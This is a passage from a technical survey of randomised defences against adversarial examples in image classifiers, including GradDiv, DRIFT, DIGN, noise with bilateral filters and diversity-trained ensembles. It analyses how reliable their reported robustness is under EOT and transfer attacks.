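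GradDiv's lead over deterministic adversarial training may be smaller than it appears. Averaging the results at budgets of 0.03 and 0.04 gives estimates at 0.035 of about 36% accuracy for GradDiv and 21% for the adversarially trained network. Zimmermann tuned the adversarial training of a deterministic network on STL-10 and reported 30.6% at 0.035. GradDiv's lead over that result would be about 5 points instead of 14, although the networks and attack settings may differ.

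On MNIST, the penalty lowered accuracy at small budgets and raised it sharply at large ones. These are the results at K = 20:

| Budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN | Adv-BNN with GradDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.40% | 99.38% | 99.14% |
| 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.74% | 97.99% |
| 0.2 | 97.16% | 97.43% | 95.80% |
| 0.3 | 94.85% | 93.83% | 88.73% |
| 0.32 | 86.41% | 90.00% | 84.54% |
| 0.34 | 50.26% | 73.62% | 77.58% |
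| 0.36 | 26.57% | 25.82% | 63.34% |
| 0.38 | 12.44% | 2.33% | 40.05% |
| 0.4 | 3.48% | 0.02% | 15.57% |

All three networks were trained against perturbations of up to 0.3, the usual test budget for MNIST. At that budget, GradDiv was 5.1 points worse than Adv-BNN and 6.1 points worse than the deterministic network. Its gains of up to 38 points came at budgets above 0.34, where adversarial training no longer protected the other two.

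One possible explanation is that the penalty made each sampled model slightly less robust but made it harder to find a perturbation that fooled most of them. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* supports such a trade-off for ensembles. To first order, it splits an ensemble's adversarial loss into the average loss of its members and three diversity terms, only one of which is gradient diversity. Improving gradient diversity alone can therefore increase the total loss.

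### Random Self-Ensemble with the same penalty

Lee and colleagues also added R_κ, with λ = 1, to Random Self-Ensemble, a network with hand-set noise. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.06% to 84.88%. At a budget of 0.03, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Attack | Random Self-Ensemble | With GradDiv |
|---|---|---|
| One averaged gradient step | 35.67% | 59.88% |
| PGD, K = 1 | 28.07% | 36.95% |
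| EOT-PGD, K = 5 | 23.86% | 27.69% |
| EOT-PGD, K = 10 | 22.40% | 24.53% |
| EOT-PGD, K = 20 | 21.65% | 25.43% |

The penalty added 24 points of accuracy against a single-step attack, but only 2 to 4 points against attacks that took repeated steps with averaged gradients. Even with the penalty, the network stayed well below the 39.49% accuracy of a deterministic network with adversarial training. Scattering the gradients at the starting image did not make up for decision boundaries that were too close to that image.

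### Stronger attacks that did less damage

The CIFAR-10 tests included Auto-PGD (APGD), a tuned version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack. It adjusts its step size based on the loss and returns to the best point found so far when progress stalls. On the deterministic network, it was slightly stronger than plain PGD, leaving 36.79% accuracy compared with 37.38% under PGD.

APGD was much weaker than plain PGD against GradDiv. With K = 10, plain PGD left 45.88% accuracy, while APGD left 68.91% using the cross-entropy loss and 73.91% using a loss based on differences between class scores. On ordinary Adv-BNN, the cross-entropy version left accuracy 16 points higher than plain PGD did.

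Noise in the loss probably explains much of this. APGD compares losses from different steps, but it samples different models at each step, so a lucky sample can make a mediocre perturbation look like the best so far. The attack then keeps returning to that perturbation and shortening its steps. An evaluator could check this by re-estimating every candidate's loss on the same large set of newly sampled models before choosing between them.

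*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that a standard attack can overstate a defence's robustness. The defence, which combines predictions from several image resolutions, had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. When building their own perturbations, the evaluators replaced the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average, changed the loss, and used up to 400 steps and 100 draws per step. Accuracy fell to about 11.3%.

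Combining every attack on GradDiv lowered robust accuracy only from 45.88% to 45.77%, so the result depends on plain EOT-PGD with K = 10. FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, left accuracy within half a percentage point of its level on clean inputs. Lee and colleagues checked for the five warning signs of masked gradients and reported none, but that does not make up for the lack of a second strong attack.

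Another figure in the comparison looks wrong. The main table lists 39.66% accuracy for Random Self-Ensemble under EOT-PGD with K = 10 and a budget of 8/255. The supplement lists 22.40% with the same K and a budget of 0.03, but this slightly smaller budget should give slightly higher accuracy. The Adv-BNN figures have no such conflict.

The attack's coarse steps may explain why it weakened on MNIST as K passed 20. It could reach the edge of the budget in four steps. After that, an accurate gradient may have moved pixels back and forth between the same few values, while a noisier one may have produced more combinations. The effect also appeared with Random Self-Ensemble, whose accuracy with GradDiv was higher at K = 20 than at K = 10 for every budget from 0.03 to 0.07.

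Lee and colleagues reported the MNIST results at K = 20, the most damaging value they tried. Repeating the attack with smaller steps and several random starting points would show whether it relied on the noise to explore. Until someone runs that test, the large MNIST gains are less certain than they appear in the table.

### Re-tests since 2021

No independent group appears to have published a re-test of GradDiv or of the networks trained by Bender and colleagues, so the results above are the developers' own. The GradDiv figures date from 2021. Among later papers on scattered gradients, *DRIFT* does not compare against GradDiv, and Ye and colleagues do not discuss it in their review of related methods.

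Related defences have mostly done badly when re-tested. Parametric Noise Injection, which was compared with GradDiv on CIFAR-10, learns how much noise to add to a network's weights or activations. Popovic and colleagues found that it made a network more accurate against ordinary PGD, but less accurate than the unmodified network when the attacker averaged gradients. In Lee and colleagues' results, it also did slightly worse than plain adversarial training under the worst attack, with 34.82% accuracy compared with 35.44%.

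Results for the same method also vary a good deal between papers. With 80 draws per step, *Learn2Perturb* measured 48.65% for Parametric Noise Injection and 51.19% for Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues measured 35.56% and 43.39% with ten draws. More draws should lower the figures, so the networks or other attack settings must have differed substantially. A gain of 2.5 points over one version of Adv-BNN may not carry over to another.

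*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) re-examined four papers that had claimed Bayesian networks were robust without adversarial training. In one case, a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very accurate but slow way of sampling weights, had reportedly kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. The corrected attack reduced this to 2.19%. It also reduced the accuracy of a network with a simpler, learned weight distribution from 93.8% to 0.07%.

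The original attacks had failed because of programming and numerical errors. The code converted class scores into probabilities twice, which weakened the gradients, and very large scores made many gradients exactly zero. Feng and colleagues warn that the double conversion is an easy mistake to make when applying a standard attack library to a Bayesian network. Bender and colleagues used such a library, so anyone re-testing their defence should check for this mistake.

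Feng and colleagues also advise attackers to average the networks' predictions before taking the gradient of the loss. Lee and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the separate losses, although their network predicts by averaging 20 sample models. A re-test of GradDiv on CIFAR-10 should therefore try the loss of the averaged prediction, with K well above 20.

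## Adding gradient scatter to a finished classifier

GradDiv changes every weight in the network, so it can't be used when a trained classifier can't be retrained. An alternative is to freeze the classifier and train only a small random component around it. DRIFT, which Guesmi and Shafique presented at ICLR in 2026, puts a randomly chosen filter in front of an ordinary image classifier. DIGN, by Ye and colleagues, adds noise to the input of an adversarially trained classifier and inserts small trainable functions inside it. Both designs raised robust accuracy by tens of percentage points with very few new parameters. However, the attacks used for the main results averaged too few random draws to show how much of that gain would remain if they averaged more.

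### Four filters in front of a frozen network

Each filter in *DRIFT* adds a small correction to the image:

f(x) = x + C₂(ReLU(C₁(x)))

C₁ is a convolution that turns the three colour channels into 16, C₂ is a convolution that turns them back into three, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each filter has about 880 trainable parameters, while the classifier M that follows it has millions. For each prediction, the system picks one of four filters and returns M(fᵢ(x)).

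By the chain rule, the loss gradient through filter i is

gᵢ = Jᵢᵀhᵢ

where Jᵢ is the filter's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) and hᵢ is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the filtered image. Two penalties push the filters' gradients apart:

- Jacobian separation: the average of cos²(Jᵢᵀv, Jⱼᵀv) over pairs of filters and random vectors v
- logit separation: the average squared cosine between the input gradients of w·M(fᵢ(x)) and w·M(fⱼ(x)), where w is a random weighting of the class scores

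Logit separation includes the classifier as well as the filter. The loss gradient is a gradient of this kind, with w set by the predicted probabilities, so the penalty acts on a direction very close to the one PGD follows. The penalty also compares each filter with no filter, to stop perturbations made on the bare classifier from working on the filtered one.

The skip connection is meant to keep each filter close to the identity, so that it hardly changes the image, but Jacobian separation pushes the filters' derivatives away from those of the identity. If the derivatives stayed close, Jᵢᵀv would be close to v for every filter and all the cosines would be near 1. The filters therefore have to react strongly to small changes in the image, even if they barely change its appearance.

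The rest of the objective is an ordinary classification loss and a loss on adversarial images. PGD generates those images by attacking the classifier without any filter. The classifier never changes, so an image gets much the same perturbation in every epoch, and the filters train against a nearly fixed set of perturbations.

An ablation on ImageNet shows what each penalty adds for ResNet-v2, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The attacks had a budget of 4/255. The "bare" attack ignored the filters, and the adaptive attack was EOT-PGD with 40 steps and K = 5.

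| Separation penalties | ResNet-v2, bare | ResNet-v2, adaptive | ViT-B/16, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.66% | 3.70% | 8.47% |
| Jacobian | 77.21% | 39.80% | 40.12% |
| Logit | 76.43% | 47.61% | 49.73% |
| Both | 76.19% | 53.78% | 56.74% |

Without separation, the filters stopped attacks that did not account for them, but almost no others. Logit separation helped more than Jacobian separation on all four classifiers tested, as expected given its closer link to the loss gradient.

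The test set was probably very small. For ResNet-v2, the clean accuracy of 84.66% and every figure for JPEG compression, a rival defence, are multiples of 1/189 to two decimal places, which suggests the test used 189 images. The standard error on 53.78% would then be about 3.6 points. The jump from 3.70% is far too large to be chance, but the 6-point gap between the last two rows could easily shrink in a larger test.

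The adaptive attack also looks weak on ResNet-v2. VMI, a momentum attack run on the bare classifier without knowledge of the filters, reduced accuracy to 53.44%. This is slightly lower than the accuracy under the white-box attack, which is a common warning sign. AutoAttack with averaged gradients reduced accuracy to 50.12%. The higher figures that *DRIFT* quotes in its discussion, 60.19% under PGD and 58.73% under AutoAttack, come from attacks that replaced the filters' derivatives with the identity. Because the filters are differentiable, this substitution discards gradient information for no benefit.

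### Averaging all four filters exactly

The main tests used K = 5, but accuracy kept falling at higher K. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Budget | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, the accuracy to quote is therefore 38.57% at most, about 19 points below the K = 5 figure. It is still 30 points above the 8.47% for filters trained without separation, so the penalties did achieve something that K = 20 does not undo. (The 81.96% in the first row is higher than the 80.48% that the same classifier scored on clean images, another sign of a small or different test sample.)

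An attacker doesn't need to sample filters here, because they can compute the loss gradient through each of the four and average the gradients, weighted by each filter's probability. This takes four gradients per step, one fewer than in the main test, and gives the exact mean, which an EOT attack reaches only with unlimited K. *DRIFT* specifies that each forward pass uses one sampled filter, but not how likely each filter is. A white-box attacker would know these probabilities, but an evaluator who doesn't would naturally start with equal weights.

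If each further doubling of K lowered accuracy by half as much as the one before, accuracy under this attack would level off near 33% at 4/255 and 12% at 8/255. This is only an extrapolation, and the arithmetic for a pool of four suggests that another factor also affected the results. With four equally likely filters whose gradients are at right angles, the cosine between the averaged gradient and that of the filter in use should be 0.40 at K = 5, 0.47 at K = 20 and 0.50 for the exact average. Going from K = 5 to K = 20 should then help the attacker about as much as an 18% larger perturbation budget. Judging by the K = 5 column, that would lower accuracy by 4 points at 4/255, but the measured drop was 19. Perhaps 40 noisy steps were too few for the K = 5 attack to converge, or a few large gradients dominated the average.

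The same arithmetic limits what scatter among four filters can do. A cosine of 0.5 means that a shared perturbation has half the effect of one aimed at a single filter. To first order, the four filters at 4/255 should therefore be about as robust as one of them at 2/255. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers are usually easy to fool at 2/255, so scatter alone would not explain an accuracy of 38%, let alone 57%. Either the filters have also made the classifier more robust in some other way, or the attack has missed many adversarial examples. The exact-average attack takes so little compute that an evaluator should run it first.

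Adding filters would help, but slowly. *DRIFT* suggests that the success of transferred perturbations falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of filters, assuming the attacker overfits to one filter at a time. Against the exact average, the cosine falls only with the square root of that number, so halving it again would take 16 filters instead of 4. The separation penalties compare every pair of filters, so they would then cover 120 pairs instead of 6.

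### The lemma with the squared cosine

The lemma behind these penalties, in full, bounds the chance of a perturbation made on filter i also fooling filter j:

p ≤ C · ε · G · cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ)

where G is the largest gradient length and C is a constant that depends on curvature and on the loss margin. As explained earlier, the first-order argument in its proof sketch supports the cosine itself, not its square.

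A simple case tests which power of the cosine is right. Suppose the losses are linear, the perturbation has length 1, and the images' distances to filter j's decision boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A perturbation made on filter i moves each image towards that boundary by an amount equal to the cosine, so it fools filter j on 20% of the images when the cosine is 0.2 and on 10% when it is 0.1. Halving the cosine therefore halves the failures, whereas the lemma's bound falls by three quarters. A large enough C can make the bound hold at any given cosine, but no single C makes it tight at both 0.2 and 0.1.

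When the cosine is exactly zero, the lemma rules out any transfer, which is false if the loss surface is curved. It also gives the same result for cosines of −0.5 and +0.5, although in the negative case a perturbation that hurts one filter helps the other. These flaws don't make the squared cosine a bad training penalty, since it discourages gradients from pointing in the same or opposite directions, and its effect weakens as they approach right angles.

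### Noise and small functions inside a robust network

DIGN starts from a network that already has some robustness. Ye and colleagues first trained a WRN-28-4, a fairly small convolutional network, with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. They then froze all of the network's weights and its batch normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals.

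Before each ReLU they inserted an adapter, a tiny network that takes one number u and returns a correction a(u). The activation becomes

ReLU(u + a(u))

Every channel has its own adapter with 97 trainable parameters, shared across all positions in the image. The network has 3,600 such channels, so the adapters add about 349,000 parameters, or 6%. The adapters output zero at first, so the original network is unchanged until training begins. An adapter can change when a feature switches on and how steeply it responds, but it cannot mix channels or use neighbouring pixels.

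The randomness comes from Gaussian noise added to the input. Its standard deviation is 0.1, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps and about three times the ℓ∞ budget. The system makes each prediction from a single noise draw and, unlike *DRIFT*, has no finite pool to average over.

The adapters learn to classify noisy images correctly and to give the same prediction when PGD has perturbed them. They produced the nearly orthogonal gradients described earlier, although the training objective does not include the angle between gradients. The mean pairwise cosine at clean images was 0.00095, compared with 0.43 for noise alone.

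The training attack may explain this. It takes ten steps and averages four draws at each one, so the objective rewards anything that makes a four-draw attack fail. Moving the decision boundaries away from the images would achieve this, but the frozen weights leave little room for that. Scattering the gradients would also work, and the adapters are well suited to it because their slope depends on u, which changes with the noise at 25 successive layers. In the finished networks, 16 to 20% of the sampled inputs to the adapters switched on or off differently than they would have under a plain ReLU. This explanation is untested. A fair test would be to repeat the adaptation with K = 64 in the training attack, which should change the result if the scatter arises because it defeats attacks that average only a few draws.

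The table below shows results at a budget of 8/255, except in the last column, which is PGD under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. K is 20 for the two CIFAR datasets and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images.

| Dataset | Base, AutoAttack | DIGN, clean | DIGN, AutoAttack | DIGN, ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.99% | 82.31% | 76.11% | 82.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.20% | 52.72% | 46.16% | 52.63% |
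| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.43% | 42.30% | 35.47% | 42.32% |

The last column gives reason to doubt that a network with 6 million parameters and no extra training data has overtaken the best deterministic networks on CIFAR-10, which reach 74 to 75%, as it apparently has. The ℓ2 attack took 24 points off the CIFAR-10 base network but only 0.09 points off DIGN, and on Tiny-ImageNet it had no effect. An average of 20 nearly unrelated gradients is mostly noise, and moving an image a short way in a random direction rarely harms a classifier. The column therefore mainly shows that the attacker had no usable direction at that K.

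### What is left without the noise

The ablations on CIFAR-10 separate the parts of the design:

| Configuration | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen base network | 46.99% |
| Base with noise added | 39.04% |
| Base with adapters, trained without noise | 45.45% |
| Adapters and weights trained jointly with noise | 45.95% |
| DIGN without its image filter | 69.99% |
| The same, with the noise removed at prediction | 37.38% |
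| Complete DIGN | 76.11% |

Removing the noise gives the attacker an exact gradient, and the adapted network's accuracy falls from 69.99% to 37.38%, almost 10 points below the base network's. Nearly all of the adapted network's advantage therefore depends on the attacker failing to find a direction that works across noise draws.

Two details soften this. First, the adapters were trained only on noisy images, so a fairer test than using noise-free images would fix one noise draw and attack that sample model exactly. Second, the 46.99% comes from the base network checkpoint that did best on the validation images, whereas DIGN adapts the final checkpoint. Adversarially trained networks often lose some robustness late in training, so DIGN's starting network may have been a little less robust.

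Without the image filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.90% at K = 5 to 68.67% at K = 30, the largest value tested. The mean cosine of 0.00095 implies that an attacker needs about 1,050 draws per step to find the common direction.

The attack did much more damage than expected from that cosine. At K = 30, one averaged gradient should have a cosine of about 0.005 with the gradient of a new draw. Even if the noise cancelled perfectly over all 20 steps, the cosine would be about 0.019. A full ℓ∞ perturbation is 1.74 long, so at that cosine it would move an image only 0.03 towards the boundary. With the noise removed, the network lost about 45 points to an attack that used exact gradients over the whole 1.74. If that loss were spread evenly over the distance, a movement of 0.03 would account for less than one point, but the measured loss at K = 30 was 14 points.

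This comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Probably either the gradients line up as the attack moves away from the clean image, or the longest ones dominate the average. In either case, the figure of 1,050 draws, which comes from cosines at clean images, overstates how hard the common direction is to find. Measuring again at the attacked images would show which explanation is right.

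The missing test would be decisive, and it is feasible because it would need only about a twentieth of the computation used to train the adapters. Attacking 1,000 images with 20 steps and K = 1,050 takes 21 million gradients. Training the adapters took 40 gradients per image for 50,000 images over 200 epochs, or 400 million.

### The bilateral filter

The complete DIGN system passes the noisy image through a bilateral filter 50 times before classifying it. This filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, in which a neighbour counts for less if it is far away or has a different colour:

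weight = exp(−distance² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−colour difference² / 2σᵣ²)

A bilateral filter smooths away fine texture and noise but keeps edges. The idea of pairing it with noise comes from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026). In that design, the network trains with the noise and the filter from the start, rather than having them added afterwards.

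They argue for the pairing geometrically, picturing the adversarial images around a clean image as a region with a fixed volume. A filter pulls a perturbed image back towards natural images, so it works against a region near the edge of the perturbation budget but not against a thin filament that reaches close to the clean image. Noise moves the image in a random direction, which usually takes it out of a thin filament but not out of a thick ball. An adversarial region would have to be thick and close to the clean image to survive both the filter and the noise. The theory assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which no real filter does.

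Stalder and colleagues note that the two components bring only modest gains on their own. Without adversarial training, a standard network on CIFAR-10 had 0.2% accuracy under EOT-PGD with K = 2. The filter raised this to 1.2%, noise to 12.0%, and noise followed by the filter to 18.9%, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the extra gain from combining them disappeared.

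They then added the pair to adversarially trained networks:

| Network and synthetic images | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with | AutoAttack with EOT, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 1 million | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 1 million | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 50 million | 71.41% (150 million) | 74.32% | 73.00% |

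Stalder and colleagues' largest network scores 74.32% under ordinary AutoAttack, ahead of the Bartoldson network's 73.71%, which they treat as the previous best without post-processing. Ordinary AutoAttack doesn't average over random draws, so it is the wrong test for a randomised network. Under the version that does, their network scores 73.00%, below the Bartoldson network. The result is still useful because their network is about half the size and was trained on about a sixth as many synthetic images.

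Ye and colleagues rebuilt the WRN-28-4 version and measured 59.40% under their randomised AutoAttack. That is about 3 points below the original result and only 1 point above the original network without noise or filter, so most of the gain did not reappear. Of the checks on defences in this section, this one comes closest to being independent.

The filter raises DIGN's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6 points. It also makes accuracy almost independent of K, with a drop from only 80.49% at K = 5 to 79.67% at K = 30. The filter may be removing the perturbation, or it may be degrading the attacker's gradient, which must pass back through 50 rounds of smoothing whose weights depend on the noisy image. Stalder and colleagues suspected that the filter caused some gradient masking in their own design, because its advantage at large budgets shrank under an attack that avoided the noise.

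The way Ye and colleagues chose DIGN's filter adds to the suspicion that it masks gradients. They tried 44 settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy under PGD with K = 20. A setting could score well on that test either by cleaning images well or by confusing this particular attack. One way to tell which happened is to build perturbations against the unfiltered network with a large K and submit them to the complete system. If they do more damage than attacks through the filter, the filter has been masking gradients.

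Two other attacks on the complete system left similar accuracies. Square, with 5,000 queries and 20 draws per query, left 75.69%, and an attack adapted from Stalder and colleagues left 75.81%. The second attack computes the gradient through a single pass with the noise off, then tests the result with the noise on. Stalder and colleagues reason that the noise has zero mean, so the filtered clean image is the average of the filtered noisy ones. That would be true of a linear filter, but the weights of a bilateral filter change with the colours of the pixels, so its average output is generally a different image. Even if the images matched, the gradient at the average input would not be the average gradient, and for DIGN the two are very different. This attack is an extra check that takes little compute, but it does not replace a large K.

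### Choosing between a retrofit and full training

DIGN's adapters contain only 6% of the network's parameters, but training them takes a lot of computation because every gradient in the training attack still passes through all the frozen layers. With 40 gradients per image instead of the usual ten, the adaptation stage takes roughly four times as much computation as training the base network. Full training can improve accuracy considerably with that much computation. The plain WRN-28-4 that Stalder and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with a million synthetic images has 58.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11 points more than DIGN's base. If an epoch covers the same number of images in both projects, those 400 epochs needed about half the computation of DIGN's adaptation stage. The 11 points are also easier to trust, because the network is deterministic and an attacker gains nothing by drawing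 more samples.

Retrofitting takes less computation with *DRIFT*, which trained its filters for 100 epochs on part of the ImageNet validation set. Both designs add little time to each prediction. DIGN takes 1.36 milliseconds per image on a fast GPU, compared with 1.04 for its base model.

The robustness of the frozen classifier matters more than the drawbacks of adding scatter. Scatter multiplies the distance to the decision boundary, and the networks to which *DRIFT* adds filters have very little distance to multiply. Someone who can still train the classifier should make it robust first and then consider scatter. If the weights can't be changed because they belong to a supplier or other systems depend on them, adding scatter to the finished classifier is the only option, and anyone doing so should compare the result with the bare classifier under the strongest attack available.

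For a robust base, comparing the retrofit with a deterministic network that used the same amount of compute for extra training should settle which is better, provided K is large enough that the retrofit's accuracy has stopped falling. DIGN would win easily if it kept even 65% accuracy at K = 1,000. If its accuracy fell towards the 37.38% it has without noise, the retrofit would have used four times the original training compute to produce a weaker network than the one it started from.

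## Testing whether perturbations transfer between sample models

A perturbation fools a randomised network only if it works on a sample model that the attacker did not have while building it. Lee and colleagues therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, in which the substitute is the average of the sample models the attacker has drawn and the target is the model the network draws afterwards. On this view, EOT broke the early randomised defences because their sample models were so alike that a perturbation built for a few of them worked on most others. An evaluator can test directly whether perturbations transfer between sample models, without measuring the angles between gradients.

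### The transfer matrix

1. Draw m sample models and save their random values, so that each model is available again later.
2. Run ordinary PGD against each model, using its exact gradient and the same test images every time.
3. Classify the images perturbed for model i with every model j, and record the accuracy as entry (i, j) of an m × m matrix.

The diagonal entries show whether each attack fooled the model it targeted, and the off-diagonal entries show how well the perturbations transfer. High accuracy off the diagonal means little transfer, provided the diagonal is close to zero. If PGD often fails on the model it targets, its perturbations will fail on other models too, whether or not the models' gradients differ. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by counting only perturbations that had fooled their own model, on images that every model classified correctly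 before the attack. The test works with any source of randomness, including diffusion models used to clean images, where each random seed gives a sample model.

Lee and colleagues drew 50 sample models from an ordinary Adv-BNN and 50 from one trained with GradDiv's determinant penalty. They attacked each model with 20 PGD steps on MNIST at ε = 0.4 and tested the perturbed images on the other models drawn from the same network. Accuracy on these images averaged 24% for the ordinary network, ranging from 4.5% to 68% across pairs of models. With GradDiv it averaged 75%, ranging from 29% to 94%.

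So single-model perturbations transferred far less on average after the training, but in the worst pair, perturbations for one GradDiv model made another misclassify 71% of images. An attacker could build one perturbation on each of 50 models, try them all on a few hundred newly sampled models, and submit whichever fooled the most, and the average over the matrix does not measure how well that attack would work.

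The budget is also larger than the 0.3 that both networks were trained to withstand. At 0.3, GradDiv was about 5 points less accurate than Adv-BNN under EOT, so a matrix at that budget would be useful too.

### Perturbations made against many models at once

Each perturbation in the matrix comes from a single model, so the matrix can miss a weakness that all the models share. Suppose the unit gradient of sample model i is 0.3u + 0.954wᵢ, where the direction u is common to every model and the wᵢ are at right angles to u and to one another. Suppose each model changes its answer once a perturbation moves the input 0.2 along that model's gradient. A perturbation of length 1 along one model's gradient moves the input only 0.09 along any other's, so it fools only that model and the matrix shows no transfer. But a perturbation of length 1 along u moves the input 0.3 along every gradient and fools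 all the models.

In terms of the earlier ceiling, one draw gives an average cosine of c and the best shared direction gives √c, which is larger by a factor of 1/√c. This factor is 1.6 for c = 0.40 and about 9 for c = 0.013. The matrix therefore overstates a network's robustness most when its gradients are most scattered.

Lee and colleagues' results show the difference on two datasets:

| Attack | Adv-BNN | Adv-BNN with GradDiv |
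|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4, one other sample model | 24% | 75% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4, EOT with K = 20 | 0.02% | 15.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, one fixed sample model | 66.32% | 75.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, EOT with K = 10 | 43.39% | 45.88% |

The two MNIST rows are not strictly comparable. The EOT figures appear to come from a network trained with the κ penalty and from predictions averaged over 20 draws, which can be consistently wrong even when only a modest majority of the sample models are fooled. The CIFAR-10 rows are a fairer comparison because the networks and the prediction rule stay the same. GradDiv's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 77.51%. Perturbations from one sample model lowered it by less than 2 points, while those made by averaging over ten draws lowered it by almost 32.

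An evaluator can also build each perturbation on k models jointly and test it on models not used in the attack. The off-diagonal average is the k = 1 case, which is also the only case *DRIFT*'s transfer lemma covers. Raising k shows how much more an attacker gains by looking for a common direction. A matrix of 50 models with 20 PGD steps takes 1,000 gradients per image, the same as a 20-step EOT attack with K = 50, so an evaluator with enough compute for only one of the two should run EOT.

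### Fixed ensembles from 2019 to 2020

Researchers had already tried to stop transfer between the members of fixed ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised members whose loss gradients pointed the same way. Their penalty was

log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members

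which is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine, and Lee and colleagues later tried a version of it for randomised networks. The members needed a leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. With an ordinary ReLU, many gradient entries are exactly zero, and the penalty then gives the weights too little to learn from.

Kariyappa and Qureshi assumed a black-box attacker who knew the architecture and training data but not the weights, and who created perturbations using their own ensemble. For five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0% at ε = 0.03. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. Training on adversarial images from another, already trained network gave 65.9% accuracy under the worst attack, and combining the two methods gave 71.3%.

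White-box results were much worse. *TRS* reported that 50 steps of PGD at a third of that budget reduced the accuracy of an ensemble trained with this penalty to 8.3%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) diversifies the members' predictions instead of their gradients. It trains all members to give the correct label the highest probability but to spread the remaining probability differently. For a picture of a dog, one member might spread it over car, frog and ship, and another over plane, truck and cat. A perturbation that pushes the first member towards "frog" is then less likely to push the second there too. The training penalty measures this diversity with the determinant of the normalised wrong-class probabilities, the same kind of volume that GradDiv later computed from gradients. Pang and colleagues proved that this term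 has no effect by itself, because ordinary training drives all the wrong-class probabilities to zero. They therefore added a second term that rewards uncertainty in the ensemble's average prediction.

With three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, their method raised accuracy under PGD from 23.4% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01. The attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. *TRS* measured the method's accuracy as 9.0% at the same budget with 50 steps. The two papers report fairly similar accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 0.02 (61.7% and 58.8%), so the ensembles were probably similar and the stronger attack probably explains most of the drop.

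In 2020 Dabouei and colleagues proposed joint gradient phase and magnitude regularisation. It spreads out the directions of the ensemble members' gradients and balances their lengths, so that no member contributes far more than the others to the ensemble's vulnerability. GradDiv's penalties do not balance gradient lengths.

Yang and colleagues took a different approach in *DVERGE*, also in 2020. They argued that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile features, patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person. Their method finds the features that one member relies on and trains the other members not to use them:

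1. Take an image x and an unrelated image xₛ with label yₛ.
2. Change xₛ slightly, until one of member i's internal layers responds to it as it does to x.
3. Train every other member to give the changed image its true label, yₛ.

The changed image still looks like xₛ, so a member that labels it correctly cannot be relying on the features that misled member i. Each member serves as the source in turn. Members don't train on attacks against themselves, as they would in adversarial training, so each can keep some fragile features of its own, which helps its accuracy on clean images.

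In Yang and colleagues' three-member ensemble, only 3 to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member at ε = 0.03 also fooled another. The figure was 60 to 70% for Pang and colleagues' method, and over 80% between two of the three members trained with Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty. But Yang and colleagues call their ensemble's white-box robustness "still quite low", and *TRS* measured it at 37.1% for ε = 0.01 and 10.5% for ε = 0.02.

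A white-box attack fooled a *DVERGE* ensemble on nearly 90% of images, although almost no perturbations transferred between its members, even at a larger budget. This is unsurprising given the earlier arithmetic for small pools, because one perturbation can have a cosine of 0.58 with each of three orthogonal gradients. Such a perturbation fools all three members if their decision boundaries lie within 58% of its length. The members also had no protection against attacks aimed directly at them.

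Adding adversarial training helped. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was more accurate on clean images and against transfer attacks, but weaker against large white-box perturbations. Yang and colleagues suggest that robust features and diverse fragile ones compete for the same limited capacity. GradDiv's weaker results on MNIST at perturbation budgets up to 0.3 may have a similar cause.

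### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

*TRS* explains theoretically why a cosine penalty can fail. The denominator discussed earlier, D below, belongs to a bound on the probability that one perturbation of length ε makes two models, F and G, both give the same chosen wrong label:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / D

D = ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²

Here ξ is a model's average loss on clean images. As before, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model has for the wrong label, B limits the length of the gradients, S is the largest cosine between them, and β limits the curvature. The bound applies only if D is positive, and it follows in five steps:

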